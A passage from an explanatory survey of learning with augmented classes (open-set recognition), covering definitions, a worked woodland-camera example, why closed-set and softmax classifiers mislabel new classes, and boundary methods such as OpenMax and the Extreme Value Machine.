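# Learning with augmented classes: classifying when new classes appear only at test time

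## The problem, its vocabulary and one worked example

Learning with augmented classes is a machine learning problem in which a program learns from examples to sort objects into a fixed list of classes, but in use also meets objects of a class that its examples lacked. It must still sort the familiar classes correctly and give everything else the single label "new". The problem arises wherever nobody can list all the classes beforehand. Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment machine learning*, describes a monitor for forest diseases that encounters a disease carried by insects never before seen in the region. Xu, Chen and Gao (2025), in *On the Learning with Augmented Class via Forests*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets a kind of object absent from its labelled road data.

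### Classification and its usual assumption

In supervised classification each training example has two parts: an instance x, which is a list of measurements describing some object, and a label y, which is the object's correct class. From many such pairs a training procedure produces a classifier f, a function that takes an instance and returns a label. A good classifier has a low risk, or expected error. This is the probability that f returns the wrong label for a fresh object from the test distribution, the one that f will face in use:

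R(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) from the test distribution.

We can't compute this number directly because we have only samples, not the test distribution itself. The standard approach assumes that training examples and future objects are independent draws from the same distribution. One can then hold back some labelled examples from training and estimate the risk from the classifier's mistakes on them. The estimate improves as the held-back set grows. Zhou lists other things that ordinary studies also hold fixed, including the features that describe the objects and, most relevant here, the set of classes.

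The known classes are the K classes with labelled training examples. A closed-set classifier must assign every object to one of these K classes.

### The problem as Da, Yu and Zhou defined it

Da, Yu and Zhou (2014) named the problem in *Learning with Augmented Class by Exploiting Unlabeled Data*. In their example, a user wants to classify pictures from the internet but has labelled only dogs, fish and birds. An ordinary classifier labels a picture of a tiger as one of these three, perhaps dog.

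In the formal version, the training labels run from 1 to K, while the test set is open: its labels run from 1 to M, with M larger than K. The classifier may return any of the K known labels or the answer "novel". For each object the error is either 0 or 1:

- If the object belongs to a known class, the error is 1 unless the classifier returns exactly that class.
- If the object belongs to any other class, the error is 1 unless the classifier returns "novel".

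The risk is the average of this error over the test distribution. It covers three kinds of mistake: confusing one known class with another, taking a new object for a known one, and rejecting a known object as new. All three count equally. This keeps the goal simple, and most later work does the same, but it is not always the right choice. A hospital, for example, may well consider missing a new disease worse than an unnecessary second look.

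Under this definition, a classifier gets no credit for telling one new class from another. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, make this explicit by combining all the unseen classes under a single label, ac, since the learner cannot know how they divide. They prefer "augmented class" to "new class" because their training data include unlabelled pictures from where the classifier will be used, so the class is already present in the data and only its label is missing. Both names are used for the same thing.

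The problem grew out of incremental learning, which studies how to update a trained model without rebuilding it from scratch. In 2002, Zhou and Z.-Q. Chen divided that field according to whether the examples, the attributes that describe them, or the classes increase. Work on the last type, class-incremental learning, mostly dealt with adding a class to a model once a few examples of it were available. Da and colleagues pointed out that this skips the step of detecting the new class.

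Computer vision has nearly the same problem, called open-set recognition. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, credit Walter Scheirer and colleagues with its first formal statement, in 2013, though face-recognition researchers had encountered the problem earlier. The usual definition, as in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), has K classes in training and N at test, of which N − K are unknown. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) still requires a classifier to identify the known classes and reject the rest, and gives the example of medical scans, where a confident but wrong known label can lead to a misdiagnosis. Da and colleagues treat open-set recognition as another name for learning with augmented classes. Zhang and colleagues call it a "cousin", which seems more accurate because open-set methods usually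 train only on labelled examples of the known classes.

Learning with augmented classes is easy to confuse with three related tasks. Classification with a reject option lets a classifier decline to answer when it is unsure, but it assumes that all the classes are known in advance and penalizes every refusal. With augmented classes, a correct prediction of "new" carries no penalty. Zero-shot learning also involves classes without training examples, but it requires descriptions of them, such as lists of their attributes. Outlier detection looks for abnormal objects, whereas an augmented class may look ordinary and can even be the largest class in the test data.

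### What data the learner has

How far anyone can get depends heavily on the data available for training.

A learner that has only labelled examples of the known classes has no information about where the new class lies. Open-set recognition usually works under this restriction, and so does out-of-distribution detection, the search for inputs unlike the training data. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) distinguishes its problem from out-of-distribution detection, which has no unlabelled data containing the new class.

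The learner may instead have labelled examples plus unlabelled test data, which are instances from the distribution the classifier will face, without their classes. Xu and colleagues call this the semi-supervised setting. Such data are often easy to collect. For example, a camera already in place produces them all day. Da and colleagues' method, LACU-SVM, uses these data, and so does Zhang and colleagues' method, but in a quite different way.

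If somebody has already labelled a few examples of the new class, the problem becomes class-incremental learning, or few-shot learning, which aims to learn a class from a handful of examples. Zhou describes how a deployed system might reach this point. It flags an unfamiliar object in a stream of incoming data, a person names the class, and after a few more instances the model treats it as known. Such a stream provides no complete unlabelled set to train on, so methods that need one do not directly apply.

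### Foxes, deer and badgers

For example, a camera in a wood sorts animals by a single feature with four possible values, called cells 1 to 4. Its labelled training pictures are half foxes and half deer. Badgers move in after training, and at test time 30% of the animals are foxes, 30% are deer and 40% are badgers.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fox falls in | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
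| A deer falls in | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A badger falls in | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Labelled data | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Test data: foxes | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Test data: deer | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Test data: badgers | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Test data: all | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The fraction of the test data that belongs to known classes is the known share, θ, here 0.6. The new share is 1 − θ, here 0.4. (Xu and colleagues use θ for the new share, so their formulas look reversed beside those of Zhang and colleagues.)

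A closed-set classifier trained on the labelled data predicts fox in cell 1 and deer in cell 3. Foxes and deer are equally likely in cell 2, and cell 4 has no labelled data, so the choice in those cells is arbitrary. Here the classifier predicts fox in cell 2 and deer in cell 4. On held-out labelled pictures, it misclassifies only the deer in cell 2, for an error of 10%. In use, it misclassifies the deer and badgers in cell 2 (0.06 + 0.16) and everything in cell 4 (0.24), for an error of 46%, though a check on labelled pictures would still show 10%.

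An obvious fix is to predict "new" in cell 4, where no labelled animal appeared. This lowers the error by 0.24, to 0.22.

In each cell, the best possible rule picks the label with the largest share of the test data. In cell 2 that is badger, with 0.16 against 0.06 each for fox and deer, so the rule answers "new" there too, although a fifth of all the labelled pictures lie in that cell. The remaining error of 0.12 comes from the foxes and deer in cell 2, which the rule wrongly rejects. No classifier can do better with this feature, because the feature does not separate the three species within that cell.

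Whether "new" is the right answer in cell 2 depends on how common badgers are. If foxes and deer are equally common, badgers are the largest group in that cell only if they make up more than 20% of the test data. Below 20%, rejecting only cell 4 is optimal.

Labelled data alone can suggest the 0.22 rule, since an empty cell is suspicious, but they give no reason to doubt cell 2. The unlabelled test data do, because cells 1 and 3 each fall from 0.40 of the labelled data to 0.24 of the test data, while cell 2 rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Foxes and deer alone could not produce that pattern if they still look as they did. A few labelled badgers would also cast doubt on cell 2, since two in five badgers land there. But if they were collected separately, they would not show how common badgers are, and the choice in cell 2 depends on that.

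### How a new class differs from other kinds of shift

Statisticians have long studied cases in which the training and test distributions differ. They mostly assume that one part of the distribution stays fixed while another changes. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before, so p(x|y) is fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate label shift with a pneumonia detector. It is trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with pneumonia, and in January it reports pneumonia in 5% of X-rays. More people have pneumonia in January, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray.

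The badger example satisfies the class-shift condition, the assumption that the test distribution is a mixture of the unchanged known-class distribution and the new class's distribution. It is not covariate shift, because p(y|x) changes. An animal in cell 2 is a fox half the time in the labelled data but only about 21% of the time (0.06 out of 0.28) in the test data. The example looks much more like label shift, with foxes and deer each going from 50% to 30% and badgers from 0% to 40%. But Lipton and colleagues require every class in the test data to occur in the training data too. Their correction weights each class by the ratio of its test proportion to its training proportion, which for badgers means dividing by zero.

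The most closely related problem is positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a two-way classifier from labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) give medical records as a natural source of such data, because a record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a missing entry does not show that the patient is healthy. Garg and colleagues note that a problem with a single known class and a new class in the unlabelled data is positive-unlabelled learning. An example would be a camera with labelled pictures of foxes, unlabelled pictures of foxes and badgers, and no pictures of deer.

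### Measuring success

Accuracy is the share of test objects that get the right answer, or one minus the error. The three camera rules have accuracies of 0.54, 0.78 and 0.88. Geng and colleagues warn that accuracy misleads when one group dominates the test set. If badgers were 95% of the animals, a rule that answered "new" every time would have an accuracy of 0.95 but get every fox and deer wrong.

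Macro-F1 guards against this by giving each class equal weight. For each class, precision (P) is the fraction of objects given that label that belong to the class, and recall (R) is the fraction of the class's objects that receive the label. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes. Under the best rule for the camera, "new" has precision 0.40/0.52, about 0.77, and recall 1, so its F1 is 0.87. Fox and deer each have precision 1 and recall 0.8, so their F1 is 0.89. The macro-F1 is 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the rule that rejects only cell 4 and 0.45 for the closed-set classifier. The rule that always answers "new" would get 0.32 when 95% of the objects are badgers.

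That calculation counts "new" as class K + 1, as Da and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do. Geng and colleagues argue that a correct "new" should not count as a true positive when training included no representative examples of the new class. They prefer to average over the known classes only, where wrongly accepted new objects still lower the precision. Their objection has some force for methods that train on labelled data alone, but much less once unlabelled test data are available. The training set then contains the new class, and leaving that class out of the average would hide performance on half of the method's task.

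The third measure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only detection of the new class. Many methods give each object a score for how new it seems and answer "new" above some threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen new object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting half. For the camera, a score that singles out cell 4 and treats the other cells alike has an AUC of 0.80. Scoring each cell by its true proportion of badgers raises this to 0.96. Zhang and colleagues report AUC because the methods they compare against often set the threshold by rule of thumb, and a bad threshold can give poor results even when the scores are good. But a working system still needs a threshold, as Geng and colleagues point out, and a high AUC doesn't show that the system can tell a fox from a deer.

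## How a classifier with a fixed list of classes mislabels a new object

A closed-set classifier compares the known classes with one another and returns the best match. It never checks whether that match is good, so it always assigns a new object to a known class.

### From scores to a name

A neural network takes an instance x and computes the scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x), also called logits, one for each known class. The classifier returns the class with the highest score. Some class always scores highest, whether x is a badger, a blank frame or random noise.

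Most networks also convert the scores into something that looks like a probability, using the softmax function:

p_k(x) = e^{f_k(x)} / (e^{f₁(x)} + … + e^{f_K(x)}).

Softmax turns the K class scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest is the classifier's confidence. These numbers depend only on the differences between scores. With only two classes, fox and deer, the confidence in fox is 98.2% whether the scores are 10 and 6 or 1 and −3. An animal that matches neither class well can therefore get the same confidence as one that matches foxes very well.

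Even a perfect softmax output p_k(x) is only the probability of class k given that the object belongs to a known class, because the labelled training data contain only known classes. The true probability in use is p_k(x) multiplied by the probability that the object belongs to a known class. In the woodland camera's cell 2, that second probability is 0.12/0.28, or about 0.43, which lowers the probability of fox from 50% to about 21%. In cell 4 it is zero. Labelled data alone are not enough to estimate this factor.

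A closed-set classifier's accuracy in use is therefore its accuracy on the known classes multiplied by the known share θ. For the camera that is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and even if it sorted foxes and deer perfectly, it would reach only 0.6. *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (Shu, He and colleagues, 2023) shows the same limit on real images. Its experiments used four datasets with ten classes each, training on six of the classes and testing on equal numbers of images from all ten, so θ was again 0.6. A plain softmax network reached an accuracy of 0.592 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.578 on Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters), 0.564 on SVHN (house numbers) and 0.559 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Dividing by 0.6 gives its accuracy on the known classes, which was between 93% and 99%. A test on only the known MNIST digits would therefore have shown an accuracy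 of about 99%.

### Why confidence is a poor alarm

An obvious remedy is to label an object "new" whenever the classifier's confidence is low. Shu and colleagues also tried this with a confidence cutoff of 0.95, and accuracy rose to 0.883 on MNIST but only to 0.595 on Fashion-MNIST.

The remedy can fail in the camera example. Suppose that a simple model computes its scores from the cell number x, with −2(x − 2) for fox and 2(x − 2) for deer. This fits the labelled data well. The model predicts fox in cell 1 and deer in cell 3, each with 98.2% confidence, and gives each class 50% in cell 2. But in cell 4 the scores are −4 and 4, so it predicts deer with 99.97% confidence. It therefore labels the badgers there as deer with higher confidence than it gives any actual deer. Using low confidence as the score for newness gives an AUC of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

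The model fails because it extends a trend from the labelled data into a region where there are none. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of neural network does this in general. A ReLU network is built from units that compute max(0, t), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The proof then goes as follows:

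1. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The input moves outward along a straight line.
2. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so beyond some point the line stays inside a single region.
3. In that region each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class with the largest rate pulls ahead of the others, and its lead increases without limit.
4. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

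As almost any input to a ReLU network is scaled up, the network's confidence in one of its known classes approaches 100%, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region. This condition almost always holds in a normally trained network. No confidence cutoff below 100% can therefore catch all these inputs. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant before softmax, doesn't help, because the top score's lead over the others still grows without limit.

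The theorem has limited reach for digital images because their pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested networks on random noise images, multiplying the images by larger and larger factors until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three other datasets. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range, and the networks still classified at least 98.7% of the images with confidence above 95%.

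The results on ordinary pictures are probably a better guide to practice. The MNIST network had a mean confidence of 0.991 on new examples of digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on clothing and 0.492 on greyscale photographs. A cutoff that accepts 95% of the digits also accepts 37% of the letters, 12% of the clothing and 0.3% of the photographs.

Some designs avoid the runaway confidence. In a radial basis function network, each class's score falls with distance from the training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that far from the data every class gets a probability close to 1/K. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class to any neural network also prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. But unfamiliar pictures are not always far from the training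 data. Hein and colleagues retrained their networks to give low confidence on noise and on the worst inputs near it. Mean confidence on clothing fell from 0.654 to 0.239, but on letters it fell only from 0.821 to 0.752. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

### New objects with familiar parts

During training, a network learns feature detectors that each respond to some pattern in an image, and it computes each class score as a weighted sum of their responses. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that a new object usually gets lower scores because it activates fewer of these detectors, not because the network detects anything new about it.

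In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image of a known class activated about ten detectors above a fixed level, while an image of one of the other four classes activated only about six. In a second network, trained on eight kinds of object such as dogs, boats and trains, blurring the main object in each picture showed which detectors depended on it. For the new image with the lowest top score, detectors that normally respond to the known object and raise its score accounted for 6.2 points of a drop of about 7.5. Across all 857 images of new objects, such detectors explained nearly all the variation in how new an image seemed. In the images that seemed least new, these detectors raised the score instead of lowering it, so a new object with enough familiar parts passes as known.

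The hypothesis also explains why standard outlier detection works badly on a network's internal features. Images of new classes tend to fall near the centre of the feature space, between the clusters of known classes. With 6 known and 4 new CIFAR-10 classes, the highest raw score gave an AUC of 0.88, against 0.60 for a method based on distance from the known classes. Better features improve detection. When Dietterich and Guyer trained on 80 additional CIFAR-100 classes, the AUC for telling 10 known classes from 10 new ones rose from 0.76 to 0.89. I trust the explanation most for image classifiers like theirs, which learned their features from labelled classes.

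New classes that resemble known ones are the hardest to detect. With 1,000 known classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Dietterich and Guyer measured an AUC of 0.82 on a set of new classes chosen to be easy and 0.73 on a hard set. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a new class so similar to a known one that the classifier confuses them with high confidence. Da and colleagues show handwritten digits from unseen classes that a standard classifier labeled as seen classes, even though it could answer "new" when no class scored above zero.

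In the camera example, a better scoring rule can detect the badgers in cell 4, but no score computed from a single picture can separate the badgers in cell 2 from the foxes and deer there.

### Models that choose from a list of names

*QueryAdapter* (2025) points out that giving a vision-language model a set of names to search for brings back the closed-set assumption. These models learn from huge collections of pictures and text, so they can name far more things than a classifier with a few labelled classes. But a familiar object still counts as new if its name is missing from the list.

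*The Cost of Omission* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this error in object detectors that take class names as text. When a detector called Grounding DINO-L was given eight names, it sometimes reported objects outside the list as one of the eight, such as a vase as a bowl. It made about 52 such errors per 100 objects outside the list, though some may be weak reports because the evaluation keeps those with scores as low as 0.05. Adding names suggested by a separate image model cut the rate to about 10 per 100, even though the detector could still report only the original eight. In a controlled comparison, removing an object's own name late in the network's processing raised the chance of a wrong report by 16 percentage points more than removing the name of something absent from the picture.

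Chat-style multimodal models make a similar error on multiple-choice questions. In *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) wrote 22,831 questions about objects, their attributes and their relations in photographs. Every question offers "None of the above", which is correct about 15% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash chose it 52% of the time when it was right, the best rate among the large commercial models. Claude-Haiku-5.5 did so 47% of the time and GPT-5 38%. Qwen3-VL-235B had the best accuracy of all 27 models on the other questions, 83%, but chose "None of the above" only 35% of the time when it was right. The 27 models don't include the strongest ones of late 2026, so current systems may do better.

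Results are much worse without an explicit "none" option. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos. The models' confidence barely changed, and almost none of them flagged the missing answer unprompted.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide this mislabelling. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick from 1,000 ImageNet names. When a model answered with a name outside the list, the evaluation replaced it with the closest name on the list. This makes sense when the right name is on the list, but if "badger" were missing, a correct answer of "badger" would be changed to another name. Of the 31,250 images they relabelled, 1,345 showed nothing on the list, and their scoring counts any answer to those as correct. Their multiple-choice test always includes a right answer.

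The models also fail to recognize some things even when the name is supplied. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 vision-language models on unusual concepts, including recent and fictional ones. They set a threshold so that about 95% of a set of unrelated pictures matched none of the concept names more strongly than that, and counted a concept as recognized if its name matched its picture above the threshold. No model recognized as many as 80%. On the harder half or so of the images, models released in 2025 averaged 52%, about the same as those from 2024 (51%). A low match does not by itself show that the model would choose a wrong name.

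### Consequences on the road and in the clinic

A well-documented accident of this general kind happened in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed a woman crossing the road. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that she was pushing a bicycle.

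In a deadly crash involving an Uber self-driving car, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian nearly six seconds before the impact, but the system "never classified her as a pedestrian", according to investigators quoted by Streetsblog (2019). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that her label alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The software predicted that she would travel along the next lane in the same direction as the car when it labeled her a vehicle or bicycle, and that she would stay still when it labeled her an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software also treated her as a new object and lost the record of her movement. The safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device, as Fortune (2019) reports.

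The case fits learning with augmented classes only in part. Pedestrians were a known class, but the software could apply that label only near a crosswalk. For a person crossing elsewhere, a design rule, rather than a gap in the training data, effectively removed the correct label from the list. The system also had an "unknown" label and used it, but this did not prevent the crash. Correctly labeling an object as new helps little if the rest of the system then assumes that the object is stationary.

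In medicine, a classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses will assign one of them to a patient whose condition is not on the list. Hein and colleagues cite a 2017 study of disease detection by Leibig and colleagues as a reported case of high confidence far from the training data, and for the finding that methods which improve confidence estimates on familiar inputs fail to detect unfamiliar ones. Hein and colleagues want a doctor to check unfamiliar inputs, but when the classifier is confident in a wrong diagnosis, nobody has a reason to refer the case to a doctor.

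### When the errors become training data

Some systems save labelling work by retraining on their own predictions, a practice called self-training. They usually keep only their confident predictions, but that precaution fails if the classifier is confidently wrong about a new class.

Suppose the camera's operators add a batch of unlabelled test pictures, equal in number to the original labelled set, and keep the simple model's predictions wherever its confidence is above 95%. The model labels cell 1 "fox" (0.24 of the batch) and cells 3 and 4 "deer" (0.48), and the operators discard cell 2. Half of the new "deer" are badgers. The operators retrain the classifier and check it on pictures held back from the enlarged set. Its predictions match the labels on the added pictures because the model assigned those labels. The only measured mistakes are therefore on foxes or deer in cell 2 of the original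 data, and the measured error falls from 10% to 5.8% (0.10/1.72). The true error in use is still 46%.

The retraining also fills cell 4 with "deer", so the cell's emptiness is no longer a clue to the new class. A method that looks for the new class by comparing labelled with unlabelled data will find a smaller difference than before.

Without the confidence filter, the model also mislabels animals in cell 2. If it breaks the tie there in favour of fox, it labels every picture from the new batch in that cell as a fox, and the share of the cell's training pictures labelled fox rises from 50% to 79%. Another batch of the same size raises it to 87%, so the model becomes confident in an arbitrary choice between two equally common animals. If a person labelled even a small random sample of each batch, they would find the badgers.

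### Rejecting known objects

A classifier that can label objects "new" may also give that label to a known object. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this error when something hides the object's familiar features. When Dietterich and Guyer tested this by blurring known objects, the AUC for telling known from new objects fell from 0.67 to 0.54, barely better than chance. A fox behind a bush could cause the same error. The classifier can also miss a new object that appears beside a known one. If foxes are a known class and badgers are not, a picture of both activates the detectors for the fox's familiar features, and the badger goes undetected.

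Changing the cutoff on the score reduces one of these errors but increases the other. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), which introduced OpenMax as a replacement for softmax, found that a softmax cutoff helps somewhat but does not solve the problem.

Tong and colleagues observed the same trade-off in multimodal models. When no option was correct, Cambrian chose "None of the above" 65% of the time, more often than Gemini-2.5-Pro, but it also rejected the correct option in 29% of the questions that had one, against 5% for Gemini. Across 20 open models, an instruction to be cautious raised the average rate of correct rejections from 26% to 37% and the average rate of false rejections from 5% to 11%. The instruction made the models answer "none" more readily, but the analysis found no improvement in their ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. Five human volunteers did better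 on a small sample of the questions, with 68% correct rejections and 8% false ones, though the strongest models beat them at picking the right option when there was one.

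## Drawing boundaries around the known classes

A classifier can avoid forcing every object into a known class by drawing a boundary around those classes and classifying anything outside it as "new". The oldest methods draw this boundary from labelled data alone. They assume that new objects lie where known ones do not. In the camera example, this is true of the badgers in cell 4 but not of those in cell 2.

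### Cutoffs, one-class boundaries and isolation forests

The simplest boundary is a cutoff on the classifier's confidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* points out that a cutoff rejects uncertain predictions, but the classifier may be confident about an unknown object. The cutoff is also hard to set. An operator can use labelled data to choose one that keeps 95% of known objects, but can't tell from that data how many new objects would get through.

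Outlier detectors describe the known data as a whole. A support vector machine (SVM) normally separates two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. A one-class SVM has only one group, so it separates the examples from the origin of the feature space and treats anything on the origin's side as an outlier. An isolation forest builds many trees, each of which splits the data on randomly chosen features until every example stands alone. Unusual examples tend to need fewer splits, so the forest gives a high anomaly score to examples that are isolated quickly.

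These detectors did badly in experiments by Da and colleagues, who compared them with an ordinary one-versus-rest SVM. The SVM trains one two-way classifier per known class and predicts "new" when no class scores above zero. On posts from 20 internet newsgroups, with five groups known, four outlier detectors did worse than the SVM in all 100 random choices of known groups. The isolation forest labeled almost every post as known. A post on an unfamiliar topic still resembles other posts, so a detector that looks for unusual posts misses it.

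### Open-space risk

In 2013 Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of how much a classifier claims without evidence. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, restate it as follows. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts x as a member of a class and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, the region far from any training example of the class, and let S be a ball that contains both O and those examples. The open-space risk is then

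R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. The closed-set camera classifier predicts deer in cells 3 and 4, and only cell 3 has labelled deer to support that, so its open-space risk for deer is 1/2. Predicting "new" in cell 4 lowers the risk to zero.

An ordinary linear classifier accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary, however far away. Scheirer and colleagues' method, the 1-vs-Set machine, adds a second parallel boundary and accepts only the slab between the two. In Da and colleagues' tests with linear boundaries, it beat the plain SVM every time on MNIST's handwritten digits, but on the newsgroups it lost 74 of the 100 comparisons and tied the rest.

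Open-space risk depends on volume, not on where new objects occur. A classifier could have a low open-space risk and a high error if most new objects fell in the small open region that it still accepts. The measure also excludes cell 2, which is full of labelled animals and so is not open space.

### Extreme-value methods

The most distant members of a class are the best evidence for how far from the known examples the boundary should lie. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Just as averages tend towards a bell curve, extremes tend towards one of a few standard distributions. For values with a fixed lower limit, such as distances, the smallest ones tend towards the Weibull distribution, which has a scale λ and a shape κ.

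OpenMax, the method of *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, draws boundaries around the known classes using a trained neural network's final scores. For each known class, it averages the scores of the training images that the network classified correctly, then fits a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances from this average. For a new image, it lowers the scores of the ten top classes according to how far the image's scores are from each class's average. It adds the amounts removed to a score for an extra "unknown" class and applies softmax to all the scores. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

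Bendale and Boult tested their method, OpenMax, on a network trained to recognise 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test set had 50,000 images of these classes, 15,000 of other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look like nothing to people but which networks label with confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax cutoff did, and 9,847 more than the network with no rejection. It often failed to reject images from unknown classes that closely resembled a known one, such as another kind of shark. Bendale and Boult also suggest tuning its settings on a sample of unknown images, which a learner with only labelled data doesn't have.

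Rudd and colleagues' Extreme Value Machine draws a boundary around each training example instead of around each class average. It works in four steps:

1. For a training example xᵢ, compute half the distance to each example of another class and keep the τ smallest values. A boundary midway between the two examples would lie at that distance.
2. Fit a Weibull distribution with shape κᵢ and scale λᵢ to those values.
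3. Compute the probability that a fresh object x lies inside the boundary of xᵢ, which is Ψᵢ(x) = exp(−(‖xᵢ − x‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ).
4. Give each class the largest Ψ among its examples. Return the class with the highest value, or "unknown" if that value is below a cutoff.

Suppose the camera records a finer measurement on the same scale as the cell numbers, with two labelled foxes at 1.0 and 1.9 and two labelled deer at 2.1 and 3.0. Let τ be 2. For two half-distances a < b, the best-fitting (maximum-likelihood) Weibull distribution has κ = 2.40/ln(b/a) and λ = b × 0.545^(1/κ).

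| Training example | Half-distances | κ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox at 1.0 | 0.55, 1.00 | 4.01 | 0.86 |
| Fox at 1.9 | 0.10, 0.55 | 1.41 | 0.36 |
| Deer at 2.1 | 0.10, 0.55 | 1.41 | 0.36 |
| Deer at 3.0 | 0.55, 1.00 | 4.01 | 0.86 |

A badger at 4.0 is 1.0 away from the nearest deer, so its highest value is exp(−(1.0/0.86)^4.01) = 0.16. A badger at 2.0 is 0.1 away from both a fox and a deer and gets exp(−(0.1/0.36)^1.41) = 0.85 for each. With a cutoff of 0.5, the method correctly rejects the first badger but wrongly accepts the second as a fox or a deer. Four examples are far too few for the theory to apply, but more would not help with the second badger, because it lies among known animals.

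The cutoff also determines whether the first badger is classified as a deer or rejected as new. For one experiment, Rudd and colleagues set it with a formula that depends on the numbers of classes in training and testing. *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) calls the formula heuristic. For two known classes and three test classes it gives 0.05, and the badger at 4.0 would be classified as a deer. In practice, nobody knows how many classes the test data will contain. Rudd and colleagues consider it more principled to treat some known classes as unknown during training and choose the cutoff that works best on them. This should work well if the real new classes differ from the known classes about as much as the known classes differ from each other.

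Extreme value theory also gives no rule for choosing τ. In an ImageNet experiment, the search selected 33,998, roughly half the training examples, which is a strangely large number to treat as extremes. On a letter-recognition test with 15 of 26 letters known, the Extreme Value Machine did about as well as the best earlier method and stored roughly a tenth as many examples.

### Better classifiers reject better

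In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) questioned whether such special methods are needed. They trained a plain softmax network and two versions of a leading specialized method on the standard benchmarks, which include digits, house numbers and small photographs. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUC for detecting new ones was 0.95.

They then improved the plain network with ordinary techniques, such as longer training and more varied distortions of the training images, and used its highest raw score in place of its softmax confidence. The improved network beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. The same techniques also improved the leading specialized method, but left it with only a negligible advantage over the plain network.

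Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. More accurate networks should be better calibrated, so low confidence should be a better warning sign. This explanation is partial because calibration on known classes does not directly measure how a network treats objects from other classes. Better features may matter more, as they did for Dietterich and Guyer, because they can move new objects away from known ones, while changing the cutoff cannot.

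The correlation was weaker across different types of network. With 1,000 known ImageNet classes, it was 0.88 for new classes chosen to resemble the known ones and 0.63 for new classes chosen to be easy. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both kinds of new class. These networks date from 2021 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

One network in the ImageNet test, a vision transformer, departed from the trend. Its makers had first trained it on a larger ImageNet collection that contained the supposedly unseen classes. This problem is much worse for large models trained on pictures from the web, because almost any class in a public benchmark has probably appeared in their training data, and usually nobody can check.

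Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. For the woodland camera, it helps if the network's pretraining included images of badgers. But a benchmark built from familiar animals would overstate how well the same network detects something new to everybody, such as an unrecorded disease. Luo and colleagues' tests with unusual concepts showed that pretrained models still have gaps.

### What labelled data alone cannot guarantee

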